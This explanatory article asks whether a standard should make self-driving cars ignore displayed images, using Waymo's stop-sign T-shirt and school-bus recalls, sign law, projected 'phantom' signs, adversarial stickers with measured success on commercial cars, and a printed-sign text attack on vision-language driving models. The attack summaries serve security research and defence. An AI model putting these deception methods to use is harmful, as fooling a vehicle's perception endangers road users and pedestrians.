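# Should a safety standard require self-driving cars to ignore images displayed around them?

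## How an automated car reads its surroundings, and three meanings of "ignore images"

A self-driving car's hardware and software do all the driving, at least on some roads and in some weather, with nobody steering or watching the road. Engineers call that hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS. Most of these systems rely partly on cameras, which record lane lines, traffic signs, vehicles and people, as well as pictures of those things. Displayed images can therefore change how the car drives. A displayed image here means any picture or text in a camera's view that is printed, painted, projected or shown on a screen, including official traffic signs.

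Carscoops reported that driverless cars from Waymo stopped for Jason Carr, a content creator in Arizona, as he stood beside a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. An obvious response is a safety standard that requires self-driving cars to ignore images displayed around them. No known standard contains such a rule. The requirements of the proposed rule would depend on how a car gets from an image to a decision, and on what "ignore" means.

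### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering society. It defines six levels of driving automation, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the person in the driver's seat is driving at Level 2 and below, even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. From Level 3 up, that person is not driving while the feature is on, but at Level 3 must take over when prompted. The chart lists a driverless taxi working in one area as an example of Level 4. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can run at Level 2 on one stretch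 of road and Level 3 on the next.

Systems below the line are called driver assistance. At Level 1 they either steer or control speed, and at Level 2 they do both. SAE International does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation because it acts only for a moment, but such braking also leaves a human responsible.

The two groups differ greatly in what happens after a mistake. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules that countries use to approve Level 2 systems, allows for the possibility that an assistance system may fail to recognise some conditions and may not comply fully with every country's traffic rules. The driver is expected to make up the difference. By UNECE's definition, an ADS manages every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was built for) without further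 human input.

The proposed rule would apply to the ADS, but much of the evidence on deceptive images concerns driver assistance, probably because that is what researchers can buy. Private cars with Level 3 features are scarce and getting scarcer. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 feature in this year's 7 Series facelift, and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models. An experiment on a Level 2 car is good evidence about what a camera-based recognition model can get wrong, but weaker evidence about a robotaxi, which may carry more sensors and a detailed map. However, a robotaxi has no driver to correct its mistakes.

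### From a camera frame to the brakes

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assumes a standard chain of four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. The perception module takes in camera images and passes a list of objects to the planning module. Most of the processing relevant to displayed images happens in the perception module.

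A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that records 30 frames a second moves about 46 centimetres between frames. Each frame is a grid of colour values. In the first step, detection, a neural network (a program that learns from training examples instead of following hand-written rules) marks the regions that probably hold an object. In the second step, classification, each region is given a label and a score, such as "stop sign, 0.94". Many networks do both steps in one pass. The score reflects how closely the region resembles stop signs in the training data, and it doesn't indicate who put the sign there.

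Size does not settle the matter either, at least in a single frame. In a simple camera model, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* covers

*w = f × W / Z*

pixels, where *f* is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. With *f* at 1,000, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 30 metres away covers 25 pixels. A 25-centimetre print on a shirt 10 metres away also covers 25 pixels.

Tracking helps by linking a region in one frame to the matching region in later frames. Once the car has driven another 5 metres, which takes about a third of a second, the real sign covers 30 pixels and the shirt print 50. Software can use this growth and the car's speed to calculate how far away each object is, and from that its true size, provided the wearer stands still.

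The software then compares the tracked object with data from other sensors and, if the car has one, a stored map. If the map shows a stop sign at the next junction but none at the object's location, the detected sign is less likely to be real. It could still be real, because road crews put up temporary signs that no map contains.

Planning predicts how other road users will move and picks a path and a speed, and for a stop sign, a place to stop. Control turns the plan into steering and brake pressure. A car that slows at *a* metres per second squared from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Under UNECE Regulation 171, a collision is imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it. At exactly that rate, a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 77 metres from 100 km/h, before counting any processing delay. At 77 metres, the stop sign in the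 example covers only about 10 pixels. The car therefore often has to act on poor evidence, because waiting for a better view uses up braking distance.

Some systems combine these stages. Some developers train a single network to turn images into driving decisions. Others have begun to use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can act on written words.

### What each sensor measures

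A camera measures brightness and colour in each direction. It is the sensor that picks up the lettering on a sign, but it gives distance only by inference, as in the calculation above. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure distance. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed of an object towards or away from the car, but radar shows shapes only coarsely. Lidar times echoes of laser light. If an echo returns after *t* seconds, the surface is *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional outline, in which a wall with a road painted on it has the shape of a wall and a stop sign on a shirt has the shape of the wearer's chest.

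A car with several kinds of sensors can still misread its surroundings. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a car using driver assistance ran into an overturned truck. According to preliminary studies, the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene, and the radar's resolution may have been too low to show that the truck was in the car's lane.

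The Taiwan crash was a missed detection, which is a failure to respond to a real sign, person or obstacle. Carr's shirt appears to have caused a false reaction, which is braking, stopping or steering for something that did not call for it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If engineers raise the score a region must reach before the car stops, the car will stop for fewer shirts like Carr's but also drive past more faded or half-hidden signs.

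Pavlitska and colleagues assessed both errors using the car industry's usual method of hazard analysis. They judged that a driver might be able to regain control after a false obstacle. They gave crafted images that cause a crash or a missed detection the worst rating for controllability, because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they explain why a fault that is tolerable in driver assistance may be unacceptable in an ADS.

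### Five kinds of displayed image

Displayed images cause errors at different points in this chain. A copy of a stop sign on a shirt or in a billboard advertisement may not confuse the classifier, because "stop sign" correctly describes what it looks like. But the copy has no authority over traffic, and only clues such as its position, size and movement, and the map, can reveal that.

An altered genuine sign poses the opposite problem, because the sign has authority but the recognition system labels it wrongly. When JRC's researchers put a sticker on a stop sign, a recognition system classified the sign as marking the end of a speed limit, although drivers still had to stop there.

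A realistic picture of a road or a person can make a car misjudge what is physically there. The car might treat a painted wall as open road, or brake for a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a van. Unlike a sign, such a picture raises no question of authority. Lidar and radar can help most with this kind of image, because what it shows has a different shape from the surface it is on.

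A written instruction works through language. An older classifier with a fixed list of traffic signs has no category for a board with "Proceed" written on it, but a vision-language model may read the word and act on it. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes an attack by Burbano and colleagues in which the model treats text on a planted sign as a command. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, cautions that this is not necessarily a danger for vehicles already on the road.

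The last case is the adversarial pattern, which is computed to make a recognition model err, often without misleading a person. One threat Pavlitska and colleagues consider is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network register an empty road. They rate the attack as moderately feasible because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

The kinds overlap. JRC presents its stickered stop sign as an adversarial attack, so it belongs under two headings, and Burbano and colleagues adjusted the colour, font size and placement of their signs as well as the words. Separating the kinds is still useful because a defence against one may not work against another. A lidar check that detects a painted wall will not help with a sticker on a real stop sign, because the sign has the right shape and is in the right place.

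### What the rule would require

The proposed rule contains two loose words, "require" and "ignore".

How binding a requirement is depends on the document. A voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it, or who must follow it because a contract or a law refers to it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, publishes guidance of this sort, such as its August best practice on training the people who assist driverless cars remotely (AVSC, 2026). Manufacturers must meet a binding regulation to do business. Under UN Regulation 171, for example, an approval authority must approve a type of vehicle against the text. Liability law determines who pays after a crash. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, though the details depend on each country's law. A court may also consider whether the manufacturer followed a voluntary standard.

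A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. In August 2026, China's industry ministry released two mandatory "standards", one for Level 2 and one for Levels 3 and 4. They take effect next January and next July, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. But a UN regulation for automated driving systems does not bind anyone yet. The United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives member countries six months to object. Binding rules also vary in strictness. In Regulation 171, UNECE uses "shall" for what a system must always do, "shall aim to" where circumstances may prevent it, and "shall be designed to" where inspectors can check the design more easily than the performance.

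"Ignoring" an image can only mean that the image has no effect, or no harmful effect, on planning and control. A car cannot skip an image before processing it, because its software can only identify an image by detecting and classifying it. The car also cannot ignore the object that carries the image, so it may disregard the print on a shirt but has to avoid the person wearing it.

That leaves three readings of the rule.

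- The literal reading: no displayed image may affect driving.
- The authority reading: only official signs may direct the car. An official sign is one that somebody with legal power to direct traffic has set up, held up or authorised.
- The outcome reading: no displayed image may cause a dangerous response.

They give different answers in quite ordinary cases.

| What the camera records | Literal reading | Authority reading | Outcome reading |
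|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign at a junction | No effect; the car drives on | The car stops | Driving on fails wherever it is dangerous |
| A stop sign on a shirt | No effect | No effect | A gentle stop on an empty street passes; hard braking in traffic fails |
| A stop sign with a misleading sticker | No effect; the car drives on | The sign still directs the car to stop | Driving through cross traffic fails |
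| A road painted on a wall | No effect | No effect | Hitting the wall fails |
| A police officer's written "road closed" board | No effect; the car drives on | The car obeys | Driving on into the hazard fails |

The police officer's board is a realistic case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises proposed guidance to accompany the UN rules. Under the proposal, an ADS would need strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents, which may be written signs or messages on a light bar. The authority reading allows a car to follow such instructions if it can tell an agent from somebody else with a board, but the literal reading forbids it.

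## Why cars must obey some displayed images

If a standard literally required cars to ignore displayed images, they would run every stop sign, because traffic signs are displayed images. Signs use words, symbols and arrows to give regulations, warnings and guidance, according to *Part 2 Signs* (2023). This is part of the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which the U.S. Department of Transportation recognises as the national standard for public roads and for private roads open to the public.

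Running stop signs would also break the law. The new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules (UN News, 2026).

Under the literal reading, a car could still obey signs without reading them if a stored map listed them. This is reasonable for a stop sign that has stood at the same junction for ten years, but it works much less well for signs that change, move or go up for a day.

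### Signs that a map cannot replace

FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) allows a reduced speed limit near a school to appear on a fixed sign, on a sign that lights up and goes blank, or on an electronic message board. The board may show the limit only during the hours when it applies. A map could store those hours, but not a change the school made that morning. The manual also permits plaques with the words "when flashing" and "when children are present". To obey the second plaque, a car has to read it and then look for children.

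A rule requiring cars to obey all official images would be too crude as well, because some official displays show numbers that are not orders. FHWA also allows the school speed-limit sign to include a panel that shows approaching drivers their own speed. If a car approached at 38 mph in a 20 mph zone, the sign would display both 20 and 38, and the car should obey only the 20.

Temporary roadworks signs are even harder for a map to capture. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 units of its driving system because the software might let a car enter and drive in a motorway construction zone, according to *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A car designed to ignore temporary signs would run the same risk, though the recall doesn't prove that any car misread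 a sign.

Two other signs move with people or vehicles. A crossing guard outside a school holds up a stop paddle, which is a stop sign on a short handle. An American school bus has a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from its side while children get on or off. Neither sign has a fixed location to map, and each applies for perhaps a minute at a time.

Radio could in principle replace all of these. A bus could broadcast that its arm is out, and a guard could carry a transmitter. But every bus, guard and road crew would need the equipment, and a car would still have to decide what to do about a bus with a broken transmitter. California's transport department, Caltrans, is planning for cars that read signs. According to its *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), the location, condition, uniformity and design of signs affect how well driving automation can read them. Caltrans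 also requires any graphics that signs carry for machines to scan to be invisible to people. A camera-readable code of that kind is a displayed image too, so the literal reading would rule out even a sign made for automated cars.

### Instructions from police and other agents

In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed UN guidance on road safety agents, meaning police officers and others with power to direct traffic. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists the proposal among the papers for a UN working group. Its examples of instructions include pulling over, giving way, moving out of the way, avoiding a particular road, not overtaking and stopping after a collision. Agents may use written signs, messages on a light bar, lights, sirens and audio messages.

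The car doesn't have to carry out every instruction without help. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal, the system may hand control to a person on board who is ready to take over. A manufacturer may also use remote intervention, or let the agent get in and drive.

Other proposals differ on how much the ADS itself must do. The draft explanation of the regulation's paragraph on agents always makes the ADS responsible for detecting agents' instructions. A change request summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would also make it responsible for responding to them, and would delete two examples of remote intervention. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would allow the ADS to be switched off so that somebody else can comply. The literal reading would rule out all of these versions, even a handover to a human, because the writing would still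 have changed what the car did.

The guidance is still a draft and would add no obligations to those in the regulation. The UN working party responsible for it has asked for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Another change request, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would add that agents' instructions and the ways they give them vary by country. A car that recognises a French gendarme may therefore need more training to recognise a Texas state trooper.

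National authorities are also working on this problem. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), from the French transport ministry, contains a method for developing safety scenarios in which automated vehicles meet law enforcement officers and priority vehicles. In the United States, NHTSA is considering chapters on emergency responders and work zones for its updated voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

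### What makes a sign official

If cars must obey some images, the natural alternative seems to be the authority reading, under which they obey only official signs. This reading needs a test for "official", and the legal test depends on who put the sign there. MoDOT's *900 Traffic Control*, the Missouri road agency's manual, defines traffic control devices as signs, signals, markings and other devices that regulate, warn or guide traffic and are placed on, over or next to the road "by authority of a public agency or official having jurisdiction". On a private road open to the public, the owner's authority is enough.

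A car's sensors can detect whether a sign looks and behaves like the ones that authorities put up, but not whether an authority put it up. FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023) lists national uniformity in the meaning and appearance of signs as one of its aims. Uniformity helps because a sign that departs from the pattern is suspect, but it also gives anyone making a fake an exact pattern to copy.

The pattern also depends on the country. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a 1968 treaty, sets common designs for the countries that have joined it but leaves them some choice. For example, UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021) proposes a revised annex in which signs that warn of danger follow one of two models. A car that crosses a border may therefore need to accept a design that would have been suspicious in the country it left.

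The table lists the main features of an official sign, using the American crossing guard's paddle as the example where the rules are specific.

| Feature | What the rules or usual practice call for | What a car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An agency, official or private-road owner with the power to direct traffic there | Nothing directly; a map or official record can support it |
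| Place | On, over or beside the road; a guard stands in the roadway | Position, with good accuracy once distance is known |
| Mounting | A post, an overhead frame, the side of a bus or a guard's hand | Usually visible at close range |
| Shape and wording | A red octagon with white letters | Visible, but a good copy passes |
| Size | At least 18 inches (46 cm) across for a paddle in the 2009 rules | Measurable only with a distance estimate |
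| Reflectivity | Reflective or lit if the guard uses it in the dark | Brightness under headlights; strength of the lidar echo |
| Person holding it | A guard whom the law authorises, in high-visibility clothing | The clothing, but not the authorisation |

Size doesn't reliably distinguish genuine signs from printed images. The paddle dimensions in the table come from FHWA's *MUTCD 2009 Edition*, and a 46-centimetre paddle is bigger than the 25-centimetre shirt print in the earlier example. However, the current manual allows a reduced school sign only 12 inches (30 centimetres) wide in the roadway. A car that ignored everything under 40 centimetres would miss some genuine signs, and a T-shirt maker could get past the limit with a larger print.

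Reflectivity is a better clue at night. Road signs are often retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source, so a sign in the headlights looks far brighter to the car's camera than ordinary cotton does. By day the camera gets little evidence of reflectivity, although lidar can pick up an unusually strong echo. Neither a bright image nor a strong echo proves who owns the sign, since anybody can buy reflective material.

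Advertising on a sign or its support suggests that the sign isn't real. A binding FHWA provision in an earlier edition of the manual barred advertising from traffic control devices and their supports. A stop sign with a brand name under it is therefore probably a picture of a sign. The lack of a brand name doesn't show that a sign is real, because a prankster can easily leave it off.

Place and mounting seem the most useful of these features in ordinary traffic, because accidental copies usually appear on shirts, vans and shop windows, where real signs don't. But these features can't expose a convincing fake that someone has planted on a post at the kerb. The authority reading therefore requires a car to decide whether a sign has legal authority, when the car can only estimate the probability from appearance, position and records.

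### A crossing guard and a stop-sign shirt

Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h is 30 metres from a crossing guard with a stop paddle and a pedestrian whose T-shirt has a stop sign on the chest. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs about 17 metres to stop. It can use the other 13 metres, or about a second and a half, to identify what is ahead. At 30 frames a second, its camera captures about 45 frames in that time.

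In the first frame, a stop paddle is hard to distinguish from a stop sign printed on a shirt. With the camera from the earlier example, the paddle is about 15 pixels wide and the shirt print about 8. The paddle's letters, which are 15 centimetres tall, are only 5 pixels high in the image. A detector may well report a person and a stop sign in both cases.

Over the next frames, the car can tell the guard's paddle from the print on someone's clothing. The paddle sticks out beyond the outline of the guard's body and moves with the hand, while the print stays inside the outline of the wearer's torso and bends with the fabric. Lidar can confirm the difference in shape if enough pulses hit the target. The guard should also be wearing a high-visibility garment.

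A crossing guard's order to stop comes from the guard's position together with the paddle. Under Federal Highway Administration rules, guards "shall not direct traffic in the usual law enforcement regulatory sense". They wait for a suitable moment to create a gap in the traffic, then stand in the roadway to show that people are crossing or about to cross and that all vehicles must stop. A guard chatting on the sidewalk with the paddle lowered isn't ordering anyone to stop. Jason Carr, whose shirt stopped Waymo cars in Arizona, was standing beside the road, where a guard would not normally stand to hold back traffic.

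The right responses to the guard and the pedestrian differ less than one might expect from their signs. The car should stop for the guard and wait. It should ignore the print on the pedestrian's shirt but still treat him as a person who might step into the road. If he does, it should brake as it would for someone in a plain shirt.

A crossing guard's stop sign changes what a car must do mainly when nobody is in the car's path. A guard standing in the far lane of a wide road stops traffic in every lane, including lanes no child has entered yet, because children may be about to run across. A man in a stop-sign shirt standing in that far lane may only be a reason to slow down. The guard's signal also requires the car to keep waiting after the first child has passed.

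A filter that removes false signs by deleting the whole patch of image around them could also delete a person wearing one. Engineers would have to make the car disregard the sign but still account for the person when planning its path.

A genuine guard who forgot the high-visibility vest fails one of the tests, but a careful driver would still stop. A parent who borrows the vest and paddle passes all the visible tests. FHWA advises local authorities to have policies for choosing and training guards, but a camera cannot show whether someone was chosen and trained under them. Stopping for the parent does little harm if children really are crossing, so strictly checking legal authority might make the car less safe in this case.

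### Waymo's school-bus recall

A car that recognises a genuine signal won't necessarily obey it. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and recorded these details in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

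On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault mainly to a software release dated 20 August, rather than to a failure of perception. Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software could determine that a car stopping or already stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

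This looks like a planning fault. The cars began to respond correctly, but their software then gave more weight to avoiding an obstruction. A test that checked only whether the software could recognise a stop arm might well have missed this fault. The fix changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighs staying stopped for a school bus with active signals.

Waymo installed that update between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. It knew of no collisions from the fault but had linked 12 traffic citations to it. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings. The two figures measure different things, since Waymo counted only citations linked to the fault.

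The update didn't end the incidents. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, then sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the arms still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gave this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary release that doesn't yet assign a cause. The question was the right one but the answer was wrong, so referring a doubtful sign to a human is not a complete safeguard either.

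Under the literal reading, the cars in Atlanta and Austin should not have stopped for the school buses at all, and were correct to drive on past the stop arms. But Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. Many people break that law. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers wrongly pass school buses and still decided on the December recall.

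## Copied and altered traffic signs

### The stop-sign shirt

In the first video that Jason Carr posted in 2024, he came out from behind parked cars in Arizona and showed the stop sign on his T-shirt, and Waymo cars stopped. Some viewers objected that the cars might have stopped because a pedestrian seemed about to walk into traffic. Carr tried again from the sidewalk, and Carscoops reports that a car still stopped. Mulach of CarExpert reports three stops in four additional tests. After dark, the cars stopped only in some scenarios, possibly because a T-shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

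The best evidence that the sign mattered is Mulach's report that the cars drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. A car would drive on after any pedestrian walked away, but Carr was still there when he hid the shirt. However, the movement he made to hide it may also have made him look less likely to cross.

Carr chose which clips to post, so there may have been unposted passes on which nothing happened. Neither report describes a run with a plain shirt in the same spot. The reports also don't state how hard the cars braked, which matters under the outcome reading of the proposed rule. The sample is also tiny. At the usual 95% confidence level, three stops in four is consistent with a true stopping rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%.

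A convincing test wouldn't need to be much bigger. Carr could stand in one spot for eight passes, wearing the stop-sign shirt for four and a plain red shirt for the other four, in random order. If the stop sign made no difference and the cars stopped four times, the chance that all four stops fell on the stop-sign passes would be 1 in 70. Nobody seems to have published a test like this on a Waymo car. Waymo did not immediately respond to Carscoops' request for comment.

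Carr thinks the cars may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a rotating stop sign. If he is right, the recognition software probably labelled the print correctly, and the system then wrongly treated him as someone with the authority to stop traffic. The software may instead have mainly registered a pedestrian with unclear intentions. These two faults would need different repairs, and a roadside video doesn't show which one occurred.

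The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard because nobody reported any harm. The entry's text is AI-generated from press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence about what the cars did.

### Signs projected on a surface or flashed on a billboard

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had already stopped a car with a copied sign in 2020, under better conditions. *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, calls a picture without depth a "phantom" if a car's software treats it as a real object (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). The researchers tested the Mobileye 630, a device that alerts the driver, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3.

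In one experiment, researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road at night. A Tesla approaching with its cruise control set to 18 mph braked to 14 mph. When the team projected a road sign, a Mobileye device gave its driver a false speed limit. A January 2020 version of the study, also called *Phantom of the ADAS*, reports that a phantom could also make a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

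The billboard experiment is the closest to Carr's shirt. For *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and put a stop sign into nine consecutive frames, which lasted half a second. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and drove the Tesla towards it on Autopilot. The car stopped. The researchers attribute this to the stop sign, which Autopilot identified. They describe no control run with the unaltered advertisement, which would have been useful because the television was itself an obstacle.

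Accounts of the study differ on how long the sign appeared. The project's web page says that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds triggered Autopilot, but the demonstration used 500. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a 2020 *WIRED* article, reports that it took 0.42 seconds to reliably fool the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye device. The web page's 125-millisecond figure therefore probably belongs to the Mobileye.

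At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres during a 125-millisecond flash and 5.8 metres during a 0.42-second flash. Software that had to detect a sign for a full second before accepting it would have rejected both flashes, but the car would have travelled 14 metres before the software accepted a genuine sign. Somebody who had hacked a billboard could also display the fake sign for longer.

The Tesla braked for the phantom pedestrian even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had no body to detect. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla's software followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on what the camera detected even if no other sensor confirmed it. They inferred this from the car's behaviour, and Tesla has not confirmed it. Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is a driver assistance feature for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Nassi partly defended the policy's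 logic, telling *WIRED* that a car which ignores everything its other sensors can't confirm "will probably have some accidents".

Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told *WIRED* that lidar would not have been susceptible, because changing the image on a billboard doesn't change the distances that lidar measures. This is persuasive for the projected pedestrian, since lidar would detect only bare road there. It is less persuasive for stop signs, because a real stop sign and a television are both flat panels. Lidar would detect a solid surface in either case, though the panel's outline might still distinguish a billboard from a sign. But the same article lists Waymo among the companies that use lidar, and Waymo's cars stopped for Carr. The Ben-Gurion team did not test any car with lidar.

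The team also built a detector, GhostBusters, that uses only camera images. After a sign detector marks a sign, four small neural networks check it. The first estimates from the surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out, whether a sign belongs there. The second checks the surface for bricks or leaves showing through. The third checks brightness, because a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one. The fourth estimates depth from how the picture shifts between frames. A fifth network combines their outputs.

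In the test, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no genuine signs. Seven research sign detectors mistook phantoms for real signs between 81% and 99.7% of the time on their own, but less than 1% of the time on average when GhostBusters was added.

A detector can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. The whole test set, phantoms included, had 5,108 images. Even if every one had shown a genuine sign, a detector that wrongly rejects one genuine sign in 1,700 would have had about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. A fleet of robotaxis passes many times 1,700 signs each day. The test images also came from the same kind of night-time driving as the training images, with phantoms on only nine surfaces. A printed shirt gives off no extra light and has no bricks behind it, so the detector would probably have to rely mainly on one of its four checks, the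 one on surroundings.

These results are six years old. HW 3 was Tesla's newest version at the time, and the tests provide little evidence of how its current software would behave. Research on defences has continued. The publisher's page for *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) lists two phantom detectors from 2024, PhaDe and DeGhost, but their publication isn't evidence that carmakers use them.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes tests of projected lane markings and obstacles, in which the projector switches on five seconds into a run and stays on for eight. According to the paper, these projections differ from computed patterns because they exploit what the model is meant to do rather than a weakness in it. Nassi and colleagues had earlier made a similar point, writing that phantoms are not bugs.

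### Stickers and posters on commercial cars

Altering a real sign exploits errors in the model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists more than a dozen ways to attack sign recognition, including stickers, laser light and shadows. One of the best known, RP2, can make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Many of these are white-box attacks, in which the researchers know the inner workings of the model they are trying to fool. Someone who wants to fool a commercial car usually lacks that knowledge, so they would have to compute the pattern on another model and hope that the car makes the same mistake. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

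Laboratory results can also be hard to apply to roads when the test signs are small, because the test distances don't correspond directly to road distances. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches designed for the edges of signs by photographing the patched signs from several distances and angles and running the photographs through research classifiers. The patches remained fairly effective, but the signs were printed on A4 paper. A sign on A4 is at most 21 centimetres wide, so at 5 metres it covers about as many pixels as a full-sized 75-centimetre stop sign at 18 metres.

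In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested patterns of this kind on real cars. They presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. They found six earlier studies that had used stickers or posters outdoors to hide a sign or create a false one. Only two of those studies had tested this on a commercial vehicle, each on one car model.

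Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars, which they call C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from 2023 or 2024) but don't say which four they used. C1 could recognise stop signs, C3 and C4 speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gave five functions to test.

Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks, which make a car miss a sign that is there, rather than appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that isn't. They chose the three published hiding methods whose patterns, made on one model, had already worked on another outdoors: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with those teams' advice. They computed each method's pattern on two research models. With five functions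 to test, this made 30 combinations, and they ran each one three times.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond its normal detection range, and drove past at 5 mph. Every car recognised every unaltered sign. A hiding attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

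| Hiding method | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful runs on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 6 of 90 (6.67%) |

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of C2, worked every time. One used RP2, which had the worst record in its original paper. FTE had the best record and had reportedly fooled one unidentified commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four cars. Success on research models was therefore a poor predictor of which attack would work on a given car.

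The team reported its findings to the manufacturers. It could not explain why C2's stop-sign function was vulnerable when its speed-limit function was not.

The actual chance that a sticker will hide a sign on the road may not be 6.67%. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%, and three successes with one as low as 29%. Wang and colleagues respond that each run contains many separate detections as the car approaches, and that they saw no variation between runs. This makes large hidden differences less likely but doesn't rule them out.

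The speed is a bigger concern. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The cars in the test therefore had about six times as long to find each sign as they would on an ordinary street, and the stickers might work better at normal speeds.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because they count the sales of all five candidate brands, including the one they did not test, and assume that one model represents everything its brand sells. All the tests measured what the car displayed to its driver, so they don't show whether an automated driving system would have driven through a junction.

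### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds and then took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after a full minute in every run, and cleared it only once they had passed the spot. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization, since the car's location determines when the sign is cleared, not the time elapsed. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. C1 no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds, the shortest wait they tested.

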